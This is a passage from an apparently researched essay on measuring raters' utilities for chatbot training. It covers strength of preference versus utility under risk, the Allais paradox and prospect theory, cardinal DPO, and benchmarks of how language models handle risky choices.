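The opposing intuition, that utility under risk reflects strength of preference, goes back to Daniel Bernoulli in 1738. *What's in a u?* (Alaoui and Penta, 2025) illustrates it with a choice between $1 billion for certain and an even chance of $2 billion or nothing. People prefer the sure billion because what it buys matters far more to them than what a second billion would buy. The economist John Harsanyi argued that preferences between lotteries should depend only on such strengths of preference. On this view, a rater who puts M at 0.90 and still chooses S has no good reason for the extra caution.

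Harsanyi's position matters to anyone who adds up the preferences of many people. A developer might rank finished responses by the sum of raters' strengths of preference, and policies by the sum of raters' utilities. Dyer and Sarin prove that using both sums is appropriate only if g is a straight line for every rater, which they call an extremely strong requirement.

Experiments can test whether the two scales match in practice. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a field study, measured both scales in 253 farmers in two consecutive years and concluded that they are distinct. But such gaps could also arise because many people treat a stated probability as if it were higher or lower than it is. An analyst who assumes expected utility has to attribute the resulting caution to the utilities, which will then differ from strengths of preference even if the person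 values outcomes on a single scale.

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, tested this explanation on 47 economics students. They first measured utility from gambles with a method that works whatever weights people give to probabilities:

1. The student compares two gambles. One pays 5,000 French francs (about $850) with probability 1/3 and 2,000 otherwise. The other pays X with probability 1/3 and 1,000 otherwise.
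2. The experimenter adjusts X until the student is indifferent. The average was 8,048 francs.
3. The student's own X replaces the 5,000 francs, and the experimenter finds a new X. This happens six times in all.

Each increase in X compensates for the same loss of 1,000 francs at the same odds, so all six increases are equal in utility. This holds no matter how the student weights a probability of 1/3, because the weight is the same each time and cancels out.

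The researchers then asked about strength, with no gambles. Starting from the student's first step, they looked for the amount whose advantage over the end of that step felt just as large as the step itself, and continued upward in the same way. The average answers were similar:

| Position on the scale | Francs, from gambles | Francs, from strength judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
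| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first two rows match by design, and none of the later differences was statistically significant.

To check that students weren't just repeating one mental shortcut, the researchers asked 34 of them for certainty equivalents, the sure amounts they found as good as a gamble. The results were in line with both scales for a gamble with a 1/3 chance of the student's highest amount from the first method, and 5,000 francs otherwise. When the chance was 2/3, they were not, at least under expected utility. Students found that gamble as good as a sure 13,329 francs on average. Under expected utility, this amount should have a utility of 0.67, but in the first method the amount with that utility was 18,023 francs.

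Earlier research had found that people treat a probability of 2/3 as if it were about 0.51. With that correction, 13,329 francs has a utility of 0.51. This amount is close to the halfway point on the first scale, which was 14,244 francs. All four sets of answers then fitted a single utility curve. Abdellaoui and colleagues conclude that once probability weights account for the extra caution, the main reason to distinguish strength of preference from utility under risk disappears. They cite a 1999 study that found similar agreement for the share of time a person suffers from migraine.

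This is good evidence that the two scales are close, but it doesn't show that they are identical. The strength judgments gave higher amounts at every step where the two could differ, by about 12% at the top. With only 47 people and widely varying answers, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The sums were hypothetical, and the comparison worked only for group averages because individual answers were too noisy. The researchers also note that the first method prompts people to think about strength indirectly, which would help explain why its results agree so well with direct judgments.

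Even if strength and utility agreed completely, a developer couldn't choose between S and R by averaging strengths, because the correction that reconciled the two scales also changes the value of gambles. Suppose a rater treats a 95% chance as if it were 80%. R is then worth only 0.80 to them, and they choose S, whereas averaging would favor R, at 0.95, over M, which is at 0.90 in both strength and utility. The developer would still have to ask about lotteries to learn how raters weight probabilities.

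### One extra number for pure risk

Howard Raiffa, who co-wrote the 1957 warning, and David Bell took an intermediate position. According to Dyer and Sarin, they denied that strength and utility are identical, but argued that a rational person's caution should be the same at every level of strength. In that case g must be a straight line or an exponential curve, like the one that raised M to 0.965.

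Alaoui and Penta reach the same two shapes by a different argument. Economists commonly assume that expected utility ties caution about money to the declining value of each extra dollar. Alaoui and Penta separate the two with a thought experiment about a second good, which they call a yardstick. It has to meet two conditions:

- When nothing is uncertain, the person ranks combinations of money and the yardstick by f(money) + y. Here y is the amount of the yardstick, and f gives the value of money in the same units.
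- The amount of the yardstick that the person already has makes no difference to their choices between money gambles.

If the person also obeys the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, their utility must be g(f(money) + y) for some increasing g. The second condition means that adding the same value to every outcome never changes a choice between gambles, so g must be a straight line or an exponential curve. A single number, α (alpha), which Alaoui and Penta call the attitude to pure risk, describes g. It is positive for cautious people, zero for neutral people and negative for those who enjoy risk.

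The separation is easiest to see in a company that cares only about profit. Each dollar is worth the same to it, so f is a straight line. Alaoui and Penta argue that α can still be positive, because valuing dollars equally under certainty doesn't restrict how the company chooses between gambles. Economists have usually concluded that such a company must be neutral to risk, although many companies buy insurance.

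Their result extends to outcomes other than money, and it suggests a cheaper way to measure utilities for chatbot replies. A developer could collect strengths for all the responses and then use gambles only to find α. Suppose a rater puts M at 0.90 in strength and finds it as good as a 96.5% chance of G and a 3.5% chance of H. Then α is 2 on this scale. If the vague answer V has a strength of 0.60, its utility is

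(1 − exp(−2 × 0.60)) / (1 − exp(−2)) = 0.81

The rater never has to consider a gamble involving V. With ten responses, finding α would take about seven answers about gambles, compared with 56 if each middle response needed its own gamble.

Dyer and Sarin proposed a similar shortcut for choosing a car. A buyer may be able to answer questions about gambles on its cost but not on its appearance. An analyst could measure both utility and strength of preference for cost, work out g, and apply it to the buyer's strengths of preference for appearance. This assumes that a person's attitude to risk is the same for different goods once strength of preference is taken into account, which Dyer and Sarin offered as a hypothesis to test. They also suggested asking experts only for strengths of preference and taking g from whoever is responsible for the decision. In medicine, doctors could judge how much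 worse H is than M, and a hospital could decide how cautious to be.

These shortcuts depend on the exact shape of g. They also need a common unit if the developer wants to use the same α for different prompts. A good yardstick is hard to find. Money provides a common unit only if people's willingness to take a given money gamble stays the same as they get richer, but Abdellaoui and colleagues report that it usually rises. Alaoui and Penta suggest an artificial yardstick, the share of a large group of anonymous strangers who each receive a small gift, and describe tests that could rule out an unsuitable yardstick.

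### Asking raters what they would pay

Whitfill and Slocum used money as a common unit to measure how strongly labelers preferred one chatbot reply to another. Labelers saw two replies to a prompt and stated the most they would pay to get the better one instead of the worse one. In a variant, the researchers assigned a value of 1 to a reference improvement and asked labelers to value other improvements relative to it.

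Five labelers, some undergraduates and others freelancers with labeling experience, judged more than 25,000 pairs of responses. They reported that naming an amount made each judgment take roughly 6–10% longer. They put a value of 6.34 on a full answer about data structures instead of a bare error message, but only 0.13 on a more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family". On a small separate set of pairs, labelers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

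Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable across labelers. This corrects for people who name larger sums for everything, but it would also remove any real difference in how much people care. Payments can distort strength of preference even for a single labeler. Dyer and Sarin point out that payments measure strength only if the value of the response and the value of money can be added together. If each further dollar is harder to give up than the last, a labeler will offer less than nine times as much for an improvement nine times as large. In the medical example, that would make M look closer to H and favor R.

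To train on the payments, Whitfill and Slocum modified DPO so that it minimizes

(reward of better response − reward of worse response − payment)²

They call the method cardinal DPO, or CDPO. On pairs held out from training, its rewards predicted the payments with a 55.92% lower mean squared error than ordinary DPO's rewards did. CDPO had an advantage because it was trained to reduce this error, but the result suggests that the payments contain information about strength of preference that DPO doesn't recover from choices.

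Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the payments don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. They expected a logistic distribution, but the payments had a sharper peak and thinner tails. This is weak evidence against the model, because the model describes the noise in choices between the same two responses and doesn't restrict how the gap in reward varies from one pair to another.

Their most direct test used two models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to say which model was better overall. Suppose one model gives a much better medical answer, while the other polishes two letters slightly better. DPO counts this as two wins against one, but under CDPO one large payment can outweigh two small ones. Each method set the mix of the two models and succeeded if it gave more weight to the model the labeler preferred.

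| Method | Success rate, all 401 cases | Success rate, 48 cases where the methods disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDPO | 90.27% | 91.67% |
| DPO | 83.29% | 33.33% |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because either choice counted as a success when the labeler was indifferent. The excess implies 12 ties among the 48 cases. In the other 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO four times. The size of the advantage is a little uncertain, because Whitfill and Slocum tried several versions of the test in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising.

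They then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on the payments. CDPO and DPO favored the preferred response about equally often, in 51.6% and 51.1% of held-out pairs. When the researchers weighted the pairs by payment, CDPO scored 56.7% and DPO 52.8%. DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style, scoring 66.7% to CDPO's 55.6%. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares replies with GPT-4's, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO 3.8%. The payments seem to have shifted training toward the improvements that labelers cared about most.

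In another experiment, with simulated preferences, CDPO achieved a 50% higher average reward than DPO. The simulation used the same rewards to label the pairs and to compute this average, so it assumed that strength of preference and utility under risk are the same.

Whitfill and Slocum's theoretical guarantee rests on the same assumption. They prove that with enough payments, their method always selects the most preferred model available. Their impossibility theorem shows that comparisons alone cannot guarantee this. In the proof, they treat each payment as a difference in von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. This requires utility to equal the value of the response plus the amount of money, so a person must be risk-neutral about money and find a sure $50 exactly as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing.

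Payments can't show whether a rater meets this condition. Like the company that buys insurance, a rater may value every dollar equally under certainty and still avoid gambles. Imagine three such raters who would each pay $90 to replace H with M and $10 to replace M with G. If their attitudes to pure risk differ in the way Alaoui and Penta describe, they can prefer different policies:

| Sure amount as good as an even chance of $100 or nothing | Utility of M | Better policy |
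| --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 0.90 | R |
| $40 | 0.93 | R |
| $28 | 0.965 | S |

The payment method would select R for all three. That choice would be wrong for anyone whose sure amount is below about $34, so in this example strong caution about money changes the correct choice, but moderate caution doesn't.

A curved g also affects trade-offs between prompts when nobody knows which prompt will come next. For a cautious person, a $10 improvement adds less utility if the original response is already worth a lot. The payments measure the size of the improvement but not how much the original response was worth.

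The three-prompt test couldn't have detected either problem because it included no gambles. A labeler who compares two known sets of replies will prefer the set with the higher total value whether g is straight or curved, so all three raters in the table would have given the same answers. The test supports using payments to decide which improvements matter most when the replies are known. To choose between S and R, a developer would also need to know how those raters respond to risk.

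## Whether people choosing between lotteries follow expected utility

If a rater finds M just as good as a 95% chance of G and a 5% chance of H, a developer using the standard gamble gives M a utility of 0.95. That number is right only if the rater ranks lotteries by expected utility. Since the 1950s, researchers have found pairs of choices that many people make but that are inconsistent with expected utility, whatever utilities the outcomes are given. Someone who chooses this way still prefers one policy to another, but the 0.95 reflects how they treat probabilities as well as how good they find M.

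### Choices that break the independence axiom

The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known examples. Kahneman and Tversky used a variant in the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory, with payoffs in Israeli pounds:

| | Safer option | Riskier option | What most people chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | 2,400 for certain | 33% chance of 2,500, 66% chance of 2,400, 1% chance of nothing | Safer (82%) |
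| Second choice | 34% chance of 2,400 | 33% chance of 2,500 | Riskier (83%) |

Let the utility of nothing be 0. For someone who follows expected utility, taking the certain 2,400 in the first choice means that

u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500) + 0.66 × u(2,400)

Subtracting 0.66 × u(2,400) from both sides gives

0.34 × u(2,400) > 0.33 × u(2,500)

Preferring the riskier option in the second choice requires the opposite inequality, so no utilities fit both answers. The only difference between the two choices is that the second replaces a 66% chance of 2,400 with a 66% chance of nothing in both options. The independence axiom implies that a change shared by both options should not affect which one a person prefers.

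Economists call this pattern the Allais paradox. A related pattern, the common-ratio effect, appeared in the same 1979 paper. There, 80% of people preferred 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Under expected utility, that divides both sides of the comparison by four, so it can't reverse the preference.

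A developer could run the same test on raters. The first question would offer a choice between S and R. The second would offer a choice between a 20% chance of M and a 19% chance of G, each with H otherwise. The second question divides the chances of M in S and G in R by five, so a rater who chooses S and then the 19% chance of G violates the axiom.

### How robust the violations are

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 questions in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*. According to IPS News' *The science behind human irrationality just passed a huge test* (2020), more than 4,000 people in 19 countries took part and answered nearly every question the same way as the original participants.

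That shows people still give the original answers to the original questions, but often not to other questions. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalyzed 81 experiments from 29 studies and call the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when payoffs are large and hypothetical, when the middle outcome is close to the best one, and when people see each lottery as a single list of outcomes and odds instead of in stages. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect*, covered 14,909 observations from 143 designs in 39 articles. They found that the common-ratio effect was also more likely when the middle outcome was close to the best, and when the second pair of lotteries had much lower odds than the first.

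Questions about medical answers meet several of these conditions. The stakes are high and hypothetical, and M is close to G whenever the choice between S and R is difficult. Raters might therefore violate the axiom on the questions a developer most needs to ask.

Some of the common-ratio effect could be noise. If everyone follows expected utility with the same utilities, and the Bradley–Terry formula describes their errors, then 80% choosing the sure 3,000 means log-odds of 1.39. In the second pair the difference in expected utility is a quarter as large, so the log-odds fall to 0.35 and only 59% choose the safer option, even though nobody's preferences have changed. But noise of this kind can't turn a majority into a minority, and in 1979 only 35% chose the safer option.

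One way to reduce the problem is to ask for valuations instead of choices. The experimenter varies the 4,000 in each pair until the person is indifferent, and independence requires the final amount to be the same in both pairs. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues proposed such a test and found no systematic violation. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) responds to that work and compares the two kinds of test.

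### How prospect theory explains the choices

Besides the curve of gains and losses that KTO adapts, prospect theory assumes that people treat probabilities as if they were higher or lower than stated. In the 1992 version, called cumulative prospect theory, a chance p of a gain counts as

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

Kahneman and Tversky estimated the exponent of 0.61 from people's choices between gambles. It gives these weights:

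| Stated chance | 1% | 5% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.91 |

People give small chances more weight than their probabilities and large chances less. The weighting curve is steepest near 0% and 100%. In the Allais choices, raising the chance of winning from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to the weight, while raising it from 33% to 34% adds only 0.005. That is why people give up the chance of an extra 100 to avoid a 1% risk of getting nothing, but not to raise a 33% chance of winning to 34%. With the 1992 value curve, the formula predicts the majority's answers to both the Allais and the common-ratio questions.

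The theory is called "cumulative" because it applies w to the chance of reaching each level or better, as Buchak's theory does with r. An outcome's weight is the difference between two such values. Suppose a policy gives G 10% of the time, M 80% and H 10%, and all three count as gains. G gets a weight of w(0.10) = 0.19 and H gets 1 − w(0.90) = 0.29, which leaves just over half for M. The best and worst answers therefore each get more weight than their 10% probability.

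### What a standard gamble measures

Suppose a rater weights probabilities this way, counts everything better than H as a gain, and is indifferent between M and R. On a scale where H is 0 and G is 1, the value of M is w(0.95) = 0.79, but a developer who assumes expected utility would record it as 0.95.

The error also depends on the form of the question. Take a rater whose true value for M is 0.90, and use two versions of the standard gamble that should give the same answer under expected utility:

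| Question | Chance of G at which the rater is indifferent | Utility of M that the developer infers | Policy the developer picks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M for certain, or a chance of G? | 98.8% | 0.99 | S |
| A 20% chance of M, or a chance of G? | 16.1% | 0.80 | R |

In both questions, the rater gets H otherwise. The developer divides 16.1% by 20% in the second row, as the independence axiom allows. Asking more questions of either kind would make the developer more confident in a wrong number.

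Loss aversion can add to the bias. If raters take M as their reference point because they could have it for certain, then H is a loss. With the 1992 exponent for losses, 0.69, a 5% chance of H gets a weight of 0.11, and the loss is also multiplied by 2.25. Such a rater rejects R once the step from H to M is more than 3.2 times the step from M to G, compared with a break-even ratio of 19 under expected utility.

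A developer could try to correct raters' answers with these formulas, but the correction depends on which formula is right. With the same exponent, a popular alternative by the economist Drazen Prelec gives a 95% chance a weight of 0.85 instead of 0.79. People also differ, so the same correction would be too strong for some raters and too weak for others.

### Measuring utility without knowing the weights

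The trade-off method, which Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe introduced in 1996, avoids choosing a formula. It is the method that Abdellaoui and colleagues used to measure students' utility for money from gambles with fixed odds. Write w for the weight of the outcome that the experimenter varies. In the first question to the students, indifference between the two gambles means that

w × u(8,048) + (1 − w) × u(1,000) = w × u(5,000) + (1 − w) × u(2,000)

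Rearranging gives

u(8,048) − u(5,000) = ((1 − w) / w) × (u(2,000) − u(1,000))

The right-hand side is the same in every question, so all the steps are equal in utility, whatever w is. In a standard gamble, by contrast, the utility is calculated from the odds a person gives as an answer, so any distortion of the odds biases the measured utility.

With medical answers, a developer would build a ladder of responses from H up to G, using two outstanding answers, E and F. Both are better than G, and E is better than F. The rater considers an even chance of E or H. The developer then replaces E with F and looks for an answer, better than H, that can replace H and make up for the change. That answer is the first rung, and it takes the place of H in the next question. If M is the 19th rung and G is the 20th, M has a utility of 0.95.

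The ladder resembles the one a developer could build from choice frequencies, but the size of its rungs doesn't depend on how easily a rater can tell two answers apart. The pharmacist and the layperson would get the same ladder if they valued the answers equally. E and F must both rank above every answer on the ladder, because the weights in cumulative prospect theory depend on which outcome in a gamble is better.

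The method has practical drawbacks. Separating a utility of 0.95 from one of 0.98 requires rungs no larger than the step from M to G, so a rater has to make dozens of trade-offs. Each trade-off needs a response at exactly the right point in the ranking. Each question also starts from the previous answer, so an error in one carries over to the next.

### Whether the weights are preferences or mistakes

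A developer who has undistorted utilities still has to decide whether a rater's weighting of probabilities is a preference or a mistake. For the rater who is indifferent between S and R, the undistorted utility of M is 0.79. If the weighting is part of what this rater wants, S and R are equally good. If it's a mistake, the developer should use the true probabilities, and R is clearly better, at 0.95 against 0.79. Treating caution about rare outcomes as a mistake therefore makes the chatbot less cautious.

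Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, argues that much of it is error. People put dollar values on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 and ten were empty. In the lottery version, a person received the contents of one random box. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the person received the average of all 100 boxes, a certain $22.50. A mirror involves no risk, so anyone who values it at more or less than $22.50 is making a mistake.

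In lotteries, people showed the fourfold pattern, overvaluing small chances of a gain and undervaluing large ones, and doing the reverse with losses. This pattern was about 97% as strong in the mirrors, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who deviated most in one version also tended to deviate most in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. If a real taste for or against risk caused these patterns, people should show them in lotteries but not in mirrors, and only 14% did. Oprea concludes that people misjudge lotteries largely because evaluating them is hard.

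Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment on *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, blame confusing instructions for its results. They found that 75% of participants made errors on comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median participant valued mirrors correctly and still showed the fourfold pattern in lotteries. Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance. About 3% did so in earlier experiments.

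Careless answers can also resemble the fourfold pattern. The correct value for a 10% chance of $25 is $2.50, near the bottom of the scale, so someone who picks a number at random will usually pick one that is too high. For a 90% chance, a random answer will usually be too low.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, points out that participants who made no errors still misvalued mirrors on average, and that the correlation between the two versions remained. About three quarters of these participants' deviations were in the direction prospect theory predicts. Oprea also says that the questions were meant to train participants, who made fewer errors as they went along. But the direction of the deviations is weak evidence, because random answers near the ends of a scale would tend to deviate in the same direction.

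In *When Are Decisions Improvable* (2026), Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues ran a larger test with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They checked whether each person understood each task, and in some versions they stressed that the riskless tasks involved no risk. Among people who understood the tasks, the common-ratio effect remained strong in risky tasks but shrank sharply in riskless ones. So choices between mirrors seem to resemble choices between lotteries mostly because some people mistake mirrors for lotteries.

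This doesn't make the common-ratio effect a considered preference. Bernheim and colleagues also found that people who understood a riskless task often still made choices that were plainly bad for them, so understanding a lottery doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Asking people how confident they are doesn't solve the problem, since many reported low confidence only because they doubted that a gamble would turn out well, not because they thought they had chosen badly.

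In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) argues that the dispute rests on a misreading of prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky never presented the weighting of probabilities as rational, and they derived it from general features of perception, so finding it in riskless tasks supports their theory. Wakker recommends estimating the distortions and removing them from people's answers before using the answers to set policy. A developer who did this would choose R for the rater above. Buchak, who thinks people may reasonably give worse outcomes extra weight, would keep at least some of the rater's caution. Experiments can show how raters weight a 5% chance of H, but not whether a developer should respect that weighting.

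### Learning from raters who weight probabilities

Another option is to fit utilities and weights together. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, using a simulated robot moving among pedestrians. The robot could take one of seven actions, such as slowing down or turning left. For each action in each scene, they simulated 50 possible outcomes and recorded five features, including collisions, distance from pedestrians and progress toward the goal.

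Simulated raters then compared actions. Some followed expected utility, and others followed cumulative prospect theory, either with the 1992 parameters and Prelec's formula for the weights or with stronger distortions. Tung and colleagues trained two kinds of learner on the comparisons. One assumed expected utility, and the other estimated the rater's distortions along with the importance of each feature. They measured each learner's regret, which is how much worse its chosen action is than the one the rater would have chosen.

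Each learner did best with the kind of rater it assumed. With expected-utility raters, the learner that assumed expected utility had the lowest regret, because the more flexible learner had to estimate extra parameters that didn't help. With prospect-theory raters, the more flexible learner's regret fell steadily as the number of comparisons grew, while the other's stayed higher. A learner that assumes expected utility can fit a strong aversion to a rare collision only by treating collisions as worse than the rater does, and more data doesn't correct that error.

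Tung and colleagues haven't yet tested the method on people. Real raters may fit neither model, and they would also have to grasp the range of possible outcomes, which is hard to learn from a few samples. The measure of success is how closely the robot's choices match what the rater would choose, so a robot scores well if it copies the rater's overweighting of rare collisions. Someone who regards that overweighting as an error would instead want the robot to learn how bad a collision is and then use the true odds.

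### Offensive replies and unusable systems

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that the independence axiom often fails for preferences between systems that write text, for a reason unrelated to how people perceive odds. Suppose a company prefers system X to system Y, and neither ever writes anything offensive. If the company mixes each, in the same proportion, with a system Z that sometimes does, it may find both mixtures unusable and be indifferent between them. The independence axiom requires it to still prefer the mixture that contains X.

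Whether this breaks the axiom depends on what the company would do with an unusable system. If it would release neither mixture, it ends up with no chatbot either way, so its indifference is little evidence of how it ranks the mixtures. Suppose a reply from X has utility 1, a reply from Y 0.9, an offensive reply −1,000, and having no chatbot 0. If 1% of replies are offensive, the mixture with X has an expected utility of −9.01 and the one with Y −9.11. Both are below 0, so the company rejects both, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky describe. Yet it follows expected utility and would pick the mixture with X if it had to release one.

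The company might also care about the whole deployment instead of single replies. For example, the first offensive reply might cause a scandal that shuts the chatbot down. If one reply in 100,000 is offensive and the chatbot sends a million independent replies, the chance of a scandal is 99.995%. Halving the rate of offensive replies only lowers that chance to 99.3%, so the company would be almost indifferent between the two rates. But it would care a lot whether one reply in a million or one in a hundred million was offensive. The company could still follow expected utility for what happens to it, but the value of a policy would not be an average over its replies, so no reward for single replies could represent that value.

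The axiom does fail if the company would have to release one of the mixtures and still didn't care which. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) describe such a preference in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*. It ranks policies with no chance of an unacceptable event by expected utility. All other policies rank below these and are compared only by their chance of the event, so the two mixtures tie. This preference also violates continuity, because no chance of the event is small enough to accept in exchange for a better answer.

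No reward function can represent such a preference, but training could still have a well-defined goal. Colaço Carr and colleagues call a policy optimal if no other policy would be better from any point the interaction could reach. They prove that an optimal policy exists if preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy half of the independence axiom, though completeness and transitivity alone are not enough. This half of the axiom requires that when B is at least as good as A, mixing both with the same C leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. Mixing may turn a preference into a tie, but it may not reverse it.

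The ban on unacceptable events passes this test, but it would be hard to apply to a language model. The usual formula for choosing the next word gives every word some probability, so every model has some chance of writing something offensive. The rule would then rank models only by that chance, however good their other replies are. A developer would need to set a tolerable rate instead, as the safety team did in Teh and Goldberg's example.

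The common-ratio effect fails the test because mixing reverses a preference. Suppose someone has a 25% chance of reaching a second stage, where they must choose between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. At the start, the two plans offer a 25% chance of 3,000 or a 20% chance of 4,000. If this person judges the plans by these overall odds and shares the majority preference from 1979, they plan to gamble. Once they reach the second stage, they prefer the sure 3,000. No policy best fits their preferences at both points, so an assistant that acts in several steps would have to follow either the original plan or the later preference.

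### When the rater is a model

Developers sometimes use language models as raters. In 2026 several groups measured how such models deal with risk, but they tested the models as decision-makers or advisers, so the results are only indirect evidence of how models would rate another system's policies.

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount that a model treated as equal to the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious, and Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. Since every gamble had even odds, the results don't show whether models overweight small chances. In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026), five of six models kept nearly the same order from most to least cautious across drone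 navigation, medical triage and investing. The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than those of 100 people, so a panel of models may underrepresent very cautious and very bold users.

The wording of a question affects models too. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice on decisions such as whether to accept a treatment. They described the same odds in two ways, for example as a 60% chance of success or a 40% chance of not succeeding. The recommendation changed in 32.4% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain", and switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. A developer who asks models about S and R could therefore get different verdicts by writing "a 95% chance of an excellent answer" or "a 5% chance of a harmful one". In a smaller test, putting the odds into a standard form before the model gave its advice reduced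 the rate of changes from 34.2% to 6.7%.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found that all twelve models they tested were risk-averse when choosing investments, unlike the nearly risk-neutral models in the token gambles. The models had to answer with a single token, which left no room to work out an average. Adding a clearly inferior third investment changed how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. They then fine-tuned an open model to several preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices closely matched the targets. A developer who used such a model as a rater would get ratings that reflect the risk attitude it was trained to have.
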